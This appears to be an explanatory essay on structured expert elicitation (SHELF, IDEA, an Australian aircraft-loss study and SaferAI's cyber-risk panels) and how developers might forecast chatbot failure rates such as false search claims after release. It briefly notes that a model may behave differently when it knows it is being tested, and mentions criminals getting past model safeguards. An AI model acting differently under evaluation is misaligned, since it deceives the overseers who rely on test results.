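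When the connected quantities are the rates of several kinds of failure, no one of them naturally comes first. For this case SHELF has the *copula* method, in which experts give a separate distribution for each rate and then the probability, c, that two of them will fall on the same side of their medians. If the joint distribution is a bell curve after suitable rescaling, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

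A c of 0.5 means no correlation, and a c of 0.75 means a correlation of 0.71. With three or more rates, the experts' answers may be inconsistent with each other, and the facilitator must then help the experts reconcile them. O'Hagan does not trust methods that fit a standard joint distribution to more than four or five quantities.

A chatbot can fail in far more than five ways, too many for a panel to hold a workshop on each. O'Hagan describes a shortcut from the European Food Safety Authority's guidance. The organisers give every quantity a rough estimate m and a margin s, then change one quantity at a time to m − s and m + s to see how much the final result changes. They hold full workshops only for the few failure rates that could change the release decision and use the rough estimates for the rest.

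## Aircraft losses carried over from one air force to another with IDEA

Experts in a SHELF workshop must agree on one distribution, which can push them to defer to a confident colleague. IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the discussion but does not require agreement. Experts research the questions and answer them privately, see everyone's answers without names, discuss them with a facilitator, and privately give a second estimate. The analyst then combines the second estimates with a formula.

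In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe IDEA as a relative of the Delphi method. Delphi experts revise their answers over several rounds of feedback without talking to each other, whereas IDEA has one discussion and one revision. Because the second estimates are anonymous, an expert can safely disagree with the most senior person in the room. The protocol doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the estimates, so an analyst can use equal weights or the classical model's performance weights.

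The Australian Department of Defence used IDEA on a problem much like an AI developer's. It was considering an aircraft that its forces had never flown, which it calls the "Skua" to hide the aircraft's identity. There were records of how many Skuas had crashed or otherwise been lost elsewhere, and the department wanted to know how many it would lose itself.

### A foreign record and a local ratio

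Analysts at the department built a model of losses from the foreign data and asked experts to adjust it for Australian conditions. *Augmenting Expert Elicitation with Structured Visual Deliberation* (van Gelder, Vodicka and Armstrong, 2016) describes the first attempt, in which experts gave two rounds of estimates and a facilitator mapped their arguments in between. In 2017 the department repeated the exercise and added calibration questions to score the experts. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) reports the results.

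The 17 target questions all had the same form. A foreign air force and the Australian one fly Skua fleets of the same size over the same years, and the foreign force loses X aircraft to a stated cause. If everything else is equal, how many would Australia lose to that cause? The causes included inexperienced crews, the weather and communications systems.

Dividing the expert's answer by X gives a ratio like the deployment ratio, except that it compares Australian service with the foreign record instead of deployment with the test. If X is 10 and the expert says 12, the ratio is 1.2. Fixing the fleet size and the years makes both counts cover the same amount of use.

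Asking about one cause at a time also shows where an overall ratio comes from. If s is a cause's share of the recorded failures and r is the ratio for that cause, then

overall ratio = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to have searched the web in 4 of every 100,000 test replies. In 3 of the 4 it never called the search tool, and in the fourth the tool broke. If experts expect the first kind of failure to be as common in use as in the test, and the second to be five times as common, the overall failure rate in use would be ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 times the test rate. The whole increase comes from broken searches, so the developer knows to test those next.

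This format works only for causes already in the record. If the foreign force never lost a Skua to bushfire smoke, X is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero Australian losses. The experts need a separate question about new causes. The format also treats causes as if they acted separately, although a novice crew may be in most danger in bad weather.

The foreign losses happened in real service, and people rarely overlook a lost aircraft. An AI developer's failure rate comes from a test. The test's designers may have picked hard cases, its graders can easily overlook a false claim, and the model may behave differently because it is being tested. The deployment ratio therefore has to cover more sources of error than the Skua ratio did.

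The developer of a popular chatbot has one large advantage over the department, because it can compare its experts' forecasts with a month of real conversations. The department would have to fly the Skua for years to learn whether its experts were right, and even then outsiders could not check the forecasts because the data are classified.

### The four-step question

For each question, the experts gave the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and their best estimate, in that order. They then stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lay between their lowest and highest. Confidence below 50% would mean that the true number was more likely to lie outside that range than inside it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues say in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts rarely mean this.

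In the classical model, the analyst fixes the confidence, usually at 90%, and the expert gives an interval to match. In IDEA, the expert gives an interval and then chooses the confidence, because people pay little attention to the exact percentage they are asked for, as in O'Hagan's taxi experiment. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a book chapter on expert advice in conservation, people are much less overconfident when they give 50% intervals or choose the confidence themselves than when they give 90% intervals.

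The main evidence for the four-step question comes from Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who in 2010 combined three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts on infectious diseases or marine animals. The researchers converted the answers to 80% intervals, which contained the truth 68% of the time. That is better than in most earlier studies, but those had different people and questions. In the two studies that also tried a three-step version, the four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

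An organiser can also ask experts to judge each other's intervals, so that Ana states how likely Ben's interval is to contain the true value and Ben does the same for hers. The 2022 chapter mentions four small unpublished experiments, with 111 people in all, in which overconfidence was about 7 percentage points lower when people judged another person's interval instead of their own.

When experts use IDEA to judge the probability of a one-off event, they give only a lowest, highest and best probability. They skip the fourth step, stating their confidence, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a probability.

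### Stretching intervals to 90%

Experts who choose their own confidence produce intervals that are hard to compare, so the analyst rescales them all to the same level. If an expert gives a lowest value L, a best estimate B and a highest value U with C% confidence, the 90% interval runs

from B − (B − L) × 90/C to B + (U − B) × 90/C.

An expert who says 8, 10 and 14 aircraft with 60% confidence gets an interval from 7 to 16.

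Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends this formula because it is easy to explain. They find that more elaborate methods make little difference to the graphs experts see before the discussion, and experts can change their numbers if the stretched interval looks wrong. But the Skua study also used the ends of the stretched intervals as 5% and 95% quantiles in the scoring and the final pools, where the choice of formula matters more.

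If an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula widens the interval too little. A 50% interval must become 2.4 times as wide to cover 90% of the curve, but the formula makes it only 1.8 times as wide, which covers 78%. Some of the overconfidence that researchers measure with this method therefore comes from the formula.

The formula works especially badly for failure rates, which can vary by powers of ten. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 8 failures per 100,000 replies, and the expert is 60% confident that the rate lies between 2 and 32. Here are three ways to turn this 60% interval into a 90% interval.

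| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA's formula | −1, which the analyst changes to 0 | 44 |
| The same formula applied to logarithms | 1 | 64 |
| A bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 0.5 | 120 |

A company that would delay release if the rate could plausibly reach 100 would release under the first interval and delay under the third, although both come from the same expert's answers. The third interval is the most sensible for a quantity like this one.

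The analyst must also decide how to split the remaining probability between the two sides of the interval. The Skua analysts put 5% on each side. An expert who is sure that the rate is at least 2, but fears that it may be far above 32, would put nearly all of it on the upper side. The organiser can ask the expert whether the rate is more likely to fall below the interval or above it.

Small counts also caused difficulty because the Skua experts often answered in whole aircraft. If the foreign force lost 4 aircraft, an expert who allowed for one more or one fewer gave a range of 25% either way. If the expert was 60% confident in that range, the formula widened it to 38% either way. Hemming and colleagues think this widening made some intervals too wide to be informative, and that this is why most experts narrowed their answers to the target questions in the second round. Some participants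 suggested asking for losses per 100,000 flying hours instead. A developer who asks for failures per 100,000 replies avoids the problem.

### From 113 invitations to nine scored experts

The department invited 113 people, of whom 23 agreed to take part and 20 finished. They ranged from new graduates to principal engineers, and their expertise covered mechanical, electrical and structural engineering and human factors. They had two and a half weeks to fill in a spreadsheet individually and could consult anyone except one another. Each then attended one of two workshops, which lasted two days.

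The calibration questions had several problems. Department staff wrote ten of them from public sources. The University of Melbourne researchers were supposed to review them, but received security clearance only after the experts had the questions. These ten asked for ratios, while the target questions asked for numbers of aircraft, and some experts were unsure which quantity to divide by which. The team sent out five more questions in the right format, then noticed that two of the 15 were effectively the same, leaving 14.

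The spreadsheet also gave links to the sources of the answers, with an instruction not to open them. Some experts misread the instruction and took the links for background reading. Others had seen the answers quoted elsewhere. The analysts excluded from the scoring the 11 of the 20 experts who had seen or already knew at least one of the sources. The nine who remained were all men. Excluding the 11 did not seem to change the equally weighted answers to the target questions much.

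Hemming and colleagues rightly call the links a mistake, but removing them would not have solved the whole problem. Almost all the questions were about past events, so an expert may already know the answers or find them by accident. An AI developer's staff could likewise have seen last year's failure rates on an internal dashboard. It would be safer to ask them about next month's failure rate for a model already in use.

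### Nine narrow intervals and a wide pool

Here are the first-round results for the nine experts on the 14 calibration questions. Width is the average width of the 90% intervals as a share of the range that all the experts' answers covered. The combined score is statistical accuracy times information, as in the classical model.

| | True values inside 90% intervals | Width | Statistical accuracy | Combined score |
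|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 36% (median) | 31% (median) | Below 0.05 for eight of nine | 0.10 at best |
| Equal-weight pool | 93% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Four performance-weighted pools | 93% | 45% to 55% | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

The median expert's intervals contained only 5 of the 14 true values, while the equally weighted pool's intervals contained 13. The pool missed a count whose true value was the highest possible. No interval could have contained that value, because the analysts had adjusted the experts' answers to stay below it and leave the room that the scoring software needs.

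The 36% figure probably overstates the experts' overconfidence. An expert who inverts a ratio writes ½ instead of 2, and may then miss the true value even if their interval reflects their uncertainty. The formula also widened the intervals too little, which will have caused a few more misses. But neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between 36% and 90%, and experts in other fields have done about as badly.

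The pool did so much better mostly because of how averaging works. In a pool of nine, each expert supplies one-ninth of the probability. If their intervals do not overlap, the pool's 5% quantile is the lowest expert's 45% quantile, since 0.45/9 = 0.05. The pool's 90% interval then runs from just below the lowest expert's median to just above the highest expert's. It will contain the truth whenever some experts guess too low and others too high, however overconfident each one is. Real intervals overlap, so this is an extreme case, but it explains how pooling nine narrow intervals can produce one that rarely misses the truth.

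If all nine experts work for the developer and believe that a new safeguard works, their errors will be in the same direction, and the pooled estimate will be narrow and wrong. A tenth colleague who shares their belief would add almost nothing, but someone who doubts the safeguard could widen the estimate enough to matter.

These benefits depend on averaging the experts' whole distributions, as the Skua analysts did. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as coral bleaching and starfish outbreaks. They put 76 people into eight groups and averaged the endpoints of the members' intervals within each group. In the first round, individuals' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time, and so did the groups'. Averaging endpoints gives an interval only as wide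 as the average expert's, so it keeps most of the overconfidence. This is probably the main reason the reef groups gained no coverage while the Skua pool gained so much, though the subject and the people also differed.

The IDEA guide still recommends averaging the ends because it is quick and participants understand it, but acknowledges that this method did poorly in some large studies.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any visible relation to the Skua experts' scores. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine experts and the best scorer gave no such details. The reef study is better evidence because it had 76 participants, and there too neither experience nor self-rating predicted accuracy. The most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended as experts.

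### What the weights added

Performance weights raised the combined score from 0.41 to as much as 0.71, but part of this gain depends on a single answer. The pool's statistical accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.66 because one of the 14 true values now fell above the pool's median instead of below it. If it had stayed below, the top score would have been about 0.57. The rest of the gain came from narrower intervals.

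The analysts also scored the performance weights on the same 14 questions they had used to set them. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, reusing questions this way more than doubled the typical advantage of performance weights. The advantage in the Skua study was only a factor of 1.7, so it may disappear on new questions. After the discussion, two of the four performance-weighted pools scored below the equally weighted one.

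The comparison between the equally weighted pool and the individual experts avoids this problem because equal weights do not depend on the answers. It is the most trustworthy result in the study, although it comes from only nine people and 14 questions.

The department could pool the experts' answers in ten ways, using any of five weighting methods on either of two rounds of answers, and none was best on every measure. Hemming and colleagues regret that nobody asked the decision-makers beforehand which qualities they valued most. A developer that fixes its weighting formula in advance should also name a fallback in case the calibration questions fail.

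### What the discussion changed

At the workshops, the facilitator showed a graph of the answers to each question and asked what could explain the highest and lowest. One question turned out to have two equally reasonable readings, so the team split it in two. A second facilitator wrote down the experts' reasons. The experts named more than 200 factors that could make Australian losses higher or lower than foreign ones, and the department could then investigate each one.

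After the discussion, eight of the nine experts gave intervals that contained more of the true values, typically two or three more out of 14. Seven experts' best estimates moved closer to the truth. Six of the nine experts still had a statistical accuracy below 0.05.

The equally weighted pool changed much less. Its intervals contained 13 of the 14 true values both times, and its combined score rose from 0.41 to 0.49, again because one true value crossed the median. The performance-weighted pools' scores fell by 0.03 to 0.22, mainly because the experts' wider intervals made them less informative. So most of the measured benefit came from the first step, having several people answer privately and averaging their distributions, which takes only an email and a spreadsheet.

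Discussion may not account for all of the experts' improvement. Between the rounds, most of the calibration questions changed from ratios to counts, which would have cleared up some of the confusion by itself. No comparison group answered twice without a discussion, and reconsidering an estimate can help on its own. In an experiment described in the 2022 chapter, averaging a person's first estimate with a second, made after considering why the first might be wrong, improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Averaging estimates by two different people improved it by 7.

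Discussion is most useful when somebody has made a mistake that nobody else can see. In an example from the IDEA guide, a group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count in a short survey of one reef. All but one participant answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. In another exchange on the same question, a participant realised that an answer of 60 should have been 0.6.

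Groupthink seems to have been a smaller problem than stubbornness. The typical reef participant who stayed for the second round changed only 3 of 13 best estimates. When people changed an estimate, the new one was closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time.

The scores also don't measure how much discussion helps experts agree on what a question means, because calibration questions have clear answers. Target questions about a new product are more likely to be ambiguous. If half the panel thinks "failure" includes a search that returned nothing, the pool mixes answers to two different questions, and no weighting will separate them. A developer should therefore hold at least a short call between the rounds, even though the Skua pool gained little from one.

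### Using the Skua format before a release

The Skua question would be new to AI but would need little change. The organiser could write: "In the pre-release test, this grader found a false search claim in 4 of every 100,000 replies. In the first 30 days of public use, in how many of every 100,000 replies will the same grader find one?" The calibration questions should use the same wording and units, with the test rates of earlier releases in place of the 4, so that the experts don't have trouble with a change of format, as the Skua experts did with ratios.

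Organisers must also decide what the experts should see first. In SHELF, experts receive an evidence dossier before they judge anything. The IDEA guide recommends keeping most background data for the discussion, so that people do not all start from the same number. The developer can combine these approaches. Experts need to know at the start how the testers chose their prompts, because they cannot judge a deployment ratio without that information. The ratios of earlier releases can wait until the discussion, and must wait if they are also the answers to the calibration questions.

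Time is a harder constraint. The guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, with 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Few AI companies will hold a release for that long. But most of the preparation goes into writing questions and finding people, and a developer can reuse both. Each release would still need a new set of test rates and a panel that had agreed to answer at short notice.

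The panel doesn't need to be large. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 remaining participants together. The guide suggests recruiting 10 to 20 people, based on practical experience and on studies that found little benefit from having more than 6 to 12. A few spare members are useful, because about a quarter of the reef participants dropped out after the first round and the Skua analysts could score only nine of their 20 experts. If the panel or the reviewers include outsiders, as they should, the developer has to arrange their access to confidential test results well in advance. The Melbourne researchers would probably have caught the mismatched questions if they had received clearance before the spreadsheet went out.

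## Experts' estimates of how AI changes the odds of a cyberattack

The Skua experts had a foreign loss record and judged how far it would apply to Australia. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has twice used IDEA similarly on language models. Its experts saw what a model could do in a security test and judged how much the model would help real criminals. Estimating how often a model fails is a different question, but it also requires judging from test results what will happen in real use.

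### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) was SaferAI's first study, a pilot. The researchers described an imaginary criminal group attacking a large company and asked experts about one stage of the attack. They told the experts that without AI the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this stage, a figure professional forecasters had supplied in another study.

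The researchers measured a model's ability with Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises whose difficulty is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed with a model's help if this were the hardest exercise the model could solve. When a new model comes out, anyone can find the hardest of the five it solves and look up the experts' answer.

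The workshop took place online and lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each exercise. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and write down a probability with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it in one of two separate groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their answer. The IDEA guide allows two to six weeks for an elicitation.

SaferAI invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Nine took part, and two of them left after an hour. The researchers excluded two of the seven who finished because those two had misread the question. The last three rows of the table are therefore based on five people's answers, three in Group A and two in Group B. The figures are averages of the experts' final answers.

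| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The best models of the time could reliably solve exercises of up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues conclude that such models raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The five final answers for the hardest exercise were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, two below the second range and three above it.

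### One test result, two readings

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real criminal work involves many connected problems at once. Its members also thought that few criminals would know how to get good work out of a model.

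Both groups accepted the test result and the baseline, but they disagreed about how much of the model's skill in the test would carry over to deployment. The baseline probability of 25% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 3. Group A's estimate of 72% is about 2.5 to 1, so its members thought the model would multiply the odds of success by nearly eight. Group B's estimate of 38% implies that it would multiply them by less than two.

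Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because Group B would object to each of them for the same reason. They suggest experiments that compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. A developer's experts could get stuck in the same way if they disagreed about whether the testers' prompts resemble what users send.

The discussions probably reinforced the split. The experts privately wrote down their first answers on the second exercise after their groups had discussed only the first. All four people in Group A gave 35% or more, and all three in Group B gave 30% or less. If the experts had been assigned to groups at random and the first discussion had had no effect, a separation this clean would occur about one time in 18. Before the last exercise, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had given them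 reason to think less about whether an exercise was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

On the fourth exercise, discussion narrowed Group A's answers from 40–60% to 55–60%, while both members of Group B settled on 33%. Discussion brought the experts within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have reported either 72% or 38% for the hardest exercise, and the agreement among its experts would have been reassuring in either case. A developer that can find enough people should also use two separate groups, and then let each group respond to the other's arguments, which the pilot didn't have time to do.

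Experts in the pilot were also asked for a single probability, without an interval. Murray and colleagues fitted a curve with an uncertainty band to the answers, but the band can reflect only how much the experts differed from one another. The two members of Group B who stayed to the end gave identical final answers on four of the five exercises, but the ranges they considered plausible may have been very different, as Ana's and Ben's were.

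### Starting from 25%

Some experts seem to have slightly adjusted the 25% they were given as the criminals' chance of succeeding without AI. Two gave 25.5% as their final answer on the easiest exercise, and another first answered 25.1% on the second exercise. People rarely arrive at such figures without starting from 25%. One member of Group B first answered 75% on the easiest exercise, then changed it to 30% after seeing the others' estimates. The 75% may have been a mistake, since it is the criminals' chance of failing without AI.

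A baseline lets experts concentrate on how much the model changes the odds of an attack. But if the baseline is wrong, the answers based on it will be wrong too, and it is unclear how to correct them. Suppose an expert is given a baseline of 25% and answers 30%, and later evidence shows that the true baseline was 10%. If the expert meant that the model adds 5 percentage points, the corrected answer is 15%. If they meant that it raises the chance by a fifth, the corrected answer is 12%. Asking each expert which they meant resolves the ambiguity and takes a few seconds.

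SaferAI later tested whether an expert would notice a false baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the researchers secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three changed probabilities, and the researchers conclude that their review process works.

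However, the researchers had warned the expert that some values might be false, and a panel would not normally expect false values. When they raised one probability from 50% to 85%, the expert proposed 60%. When they raised another from 70% to 90%, the expert said only that it felt a little high. An expert can evidently catch a large error when looking for one, but the correction may still be too close to the false number. A better test would give two halves of a panel different baselines and compare their answers.

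The order of the exercises may also have biased the estimates. Everyone saw them from easiest to hardest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The estimates should rise, since a model that can solve harder exercises ought to be at least as useful, but the habit of adding a few points could determine the size of the increase. Two of the three remaining members of Group A gave lower answers on the third exercise than on the second, one of them because the third seemed more tedious than hard. Those answers are inconsistent if the model could also solve the easier exercise, and a facilitator with more than five minutes for the discussion could have pointed this out. Starting different experts at different exercises would show how much the order matters.

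### Agreeing on the question

During the workshop, experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or had solved it once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering with slightly different assumptions, so some of the spread in their answers came from interpreting the question differently.

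According to the methodology paper, when Murray and colleagues call an exercise the hardest a model can solve, they mean that the model succeeds on it more than nine times in ten, does as well on easier exercises, and usually fails on harder ones.

An earlier project on modelling transformative AI risks started with this problem. Before asking for any probabilities, its researchers planned to have experts sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. Two experts who sort the cards differently may mean different things by the same word, and an average of their probabilities would then have no clear meaning. The method suits a subject whose basic terms are in dispute, but the researchers had tried it only among themselves when they described it.

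### Fifty intervals from each expert

In the second study, published in December 2025, experts had far more time and far more to do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. A human panel provided the estimates for one of them, in which a small criminal group extorts money from a small business. Language models playing the part of experts provided the estimates for the rest. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel, and nine agreed to take part.

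The model calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attackers have passed the one before. The panel estimated ten factors. Six were probabilities, and the other four were the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the ransom and the cost of recovery.

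For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. The levels came from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each estimate used IDEA's four-step question. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by experienced forecasters, and then answered again. According to the methodology paper, one such model takes up to a month of part-time work.

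One of the largest disagreements over a probability was about whether a model that does well in security tests would also help criminals negotiate a ransom, a question that had also divided experts in the pilot. Some experts argued that this was a fair inference for older models, whose skills all tended to improve together, but that newer models get much more training on technical problems and so may be good at programming but mediocre at negotiating. The same doubt applies whenever a developer uses a test of one kind of behaviour to predict another.

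To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a distribution to each estimate and ran a simulation many times. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get the yearly damage. All nine experts had the same chance of being picked, so the result is an equally weighted linear pool of their views on yearly damage.

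Calculating each expert's chance for the whole attack before averaging makes a large difference when the attack has many stages. Suppose an attack has six stages, and one expert gives each a 20% chance of success while another gives each 80%. The first expert's chance for the whole attack is 0.2⁶, or 0.006%, and the second's is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The average of the two is 13%. If the analyst instead averaged the experts at each stage, every stage would have a 50% chance and the whole attack only 1.6%. Averaging by stage ignores the correlation within each expert's estimates, since an expert who gives one stage a high chance tends to give the others a high chance too. Anyone who breaks a rare AI failure into steps should therefore multiply each expert's numbers first and average afterwards.

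The simulation applies this reasoning only partly, because it draws each of an expert's factors independently. An expert who has overestimated how much AI helps at the first stage has probably overestimated it at the third too, and ignoring this correlation makes each expert's range for the total too narrow.

### Where the experts spread apart

The panel disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. As the exercises became harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Murray and colleagues think some of the growth reflects real uncertainty about how very capable models would affect crime, but they add that the whole pattern could arise because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a stage already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can raise that by two-thirds at most, whereas it could multiply the number of attempts by ten.

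The pilot is a useful comparison because it asked only about a probability, and its experts' answers did spread further apart on harder exercises. Their final answers covered less than 5 percentage points on the easiest exercise and 37 on the hardest. The pilot's baseline of 25% left the experts much more room to disagree than stages that start at 60% or 70%. A failure rate of a few per 100,000 could rise a thousandfold, so in practice it will behave like an unbounded quantity. Disagreement is likely to be widest about the new abilities that developers have the least experience with.

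The uncertainty about total damage also became more skewed toward high values as AI ability rose. In the panel's results with AI, more than three-quarters of the simulations produced less damage than the average, which was raised by a few very large values. A developer who saw only the average would mistake it for a typical outcome.

Those few large values depend heavily on the type of curve. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used the PERT distribution, which has a lower end a, a peak m and an upper end b, and an average of

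(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If an expert's estimate of attempts per year peaks at 10 and the fitted curve runs from 5 to 40, the average is about 14. The curve gives zero probability to anything above 40. That limit comes from the fitting procedure, and no expert said larger values were impossible. A curve without an upper limit would be safer for a failure rate, which might turn out to be many times higher than anyone expected.

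Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they also asked experts about averages, and people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they judge an average. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the last costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will say $1 million. The researchers recommend modelling such extremes separately. Asking experts to estimate the number of failures largely avoids this problem, but it returns when a developer asks how much harm those failures will do.

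Routes that nobody has listed are missing altogether. When attackers can take any of several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two attack routes with success chances of 30% and 20% give an overall chance of 44%. An unlisted third route with a 10% chance would raise this to about 50%. Analysts normally add an allowance for unlisted routes, but the methodology paper sets it to zero for simplicity. That was reasonable in a first attempt, but a developer should not do the same.

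The experts imagined a model that solves every exercise up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Real models are less orderly, so their results must be converted before the experts' estimates can be applied to them. Murray and colleagues ranked BountyBench's 47 exercises by difficulty and found that the best model on record had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks together and treated the model as equivalent to one that solves the 14 easiest. But a model that fails most of the easy exercises and solves three of the hard ones is not much like the one the experts imagined. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

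### Nobody scored the experts

Neither study reports calibration questions of the kind used in the classical model. The methodology paper lists "simple calibration exercises" among the experts' preparation but gives no scores, and the simulation weighted all experts equally. There is therefore no evidence on how often these experts' intervals contain the true value, and the Skua experts' narrow intervals are a reason for caution.

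As a substitute for a score, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the group's average. They reasoned that someone who disagrees with well-informed colleagues ought to be less sure. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The researchers take this as a sign that some experts may be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

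The check is easy to run, but it favors experts who agree with the rest of the panel. An expert who knows something the others have missed should give a confident estimate far from the average, and would score badly for it. If all nine experts share a mistake, they can all score well. The researchers concede that the whole panel might be far from the true value, which calibration questions are meant to test.

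Simple consistency checks found two answers worth querying. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which implies that AI would hinder the criminals, and may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability, which could be carelessness or a considered view that technical skill makes no difference to that factor. The facilitator can ask the experts about these answers if somebody runs the checks before the discussion.

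Real outcomes would be better still, but they are hard to get because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The methodology paper proposes registering predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. It also suggests tracking changes in the attacks that security companies record, but AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so it would be difficult to attribute a change to a particular model.

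### What 272 experts judged instead

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent elicitation on AI risk, which covered a much broader question. This Delphi study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Between rounds, the experts saw everyone's anonymized answers and reasons.

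The study divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and the experts judged only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would be over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

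On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes, and a 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With sensible efforts to reduce the risks, the two highest estimates fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts considered AI's users and the public most exposed to these risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for reducing them.

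Asking experts to spread points over levels is a sound way to elicit a distribution, much like SHELF's roulette method. But Saeri and colleagues say the results summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

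None of these figures is a failure rate, because none refers to a particular system or a unit of use. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers every AI system, and it depends on what criminals, armies and governments do as well as on how the systems behave. It can't be converted to a rate per reply by dividing it by the number of replies chatbots will give in five years, because most of these outcomes aren't caused by a single faulty reply. Concentration of power, another of the 24 risks, could result from AI systems that work perfectly.

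The figures are also nearly impossible to check, because even if the 21% is right, there is a 79% chance that five years would pass without such a catastrophe.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related, so it can't be found by adding them together. If the 18 risks at 10% or more were independent, the chance would be at least 85%. If the same few disasters accounted for all of them, it could be as low as about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this joint probability, and they caution readers against inferring it. A developer who elicits separate rates for several kinds of chatbot failure faces a smaller version of the problem, because one bad reply can belong to two kinds.

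A company can use a five-year severity judgment to help decide which failures need a careful elicitation, but not as the prior for any of those failures.

### From an attacker's success to a model's failure

SaferAI's format is closer to what a developer needs, because experts estimate a real-world value given a test result. For a chatbot, the organiser might ask, "If the pre-release test finds 8 false search claims in 200,000 replies, how many will the same grader find per 100,000 replies in the first 30 days of public use?" The organiser can repeat the question with 2 and 32 false claims in the test, as in SHELF's extension method.

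Estimating failure rates requires a different test as well as different wording. Cybench measures whether a model can do something when it tries, whereas a failure rate measures how often a model does something it should not. A model that can search the web well may still claim a search it never made. SaferAI's experts could expect more ability to mean more risk, but more ability may raise or lower a model's own failure rate, so experts estimating that rate have to judge the direction of the change as well as its size.

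Safeguards would also have to come into the question. Both studies assumed that criminals have full use of the model. If only half of them could get past its safeguards and the rest had to manage without AI, the pilot's 58% for the hardest exercise would fall to

0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 25% ≈ 42%.

A developer's experts should assess the finished product with its filters on, because that is what users use. If they assess the model without filters, someone must also estimate how many of its failures the filters will catch.

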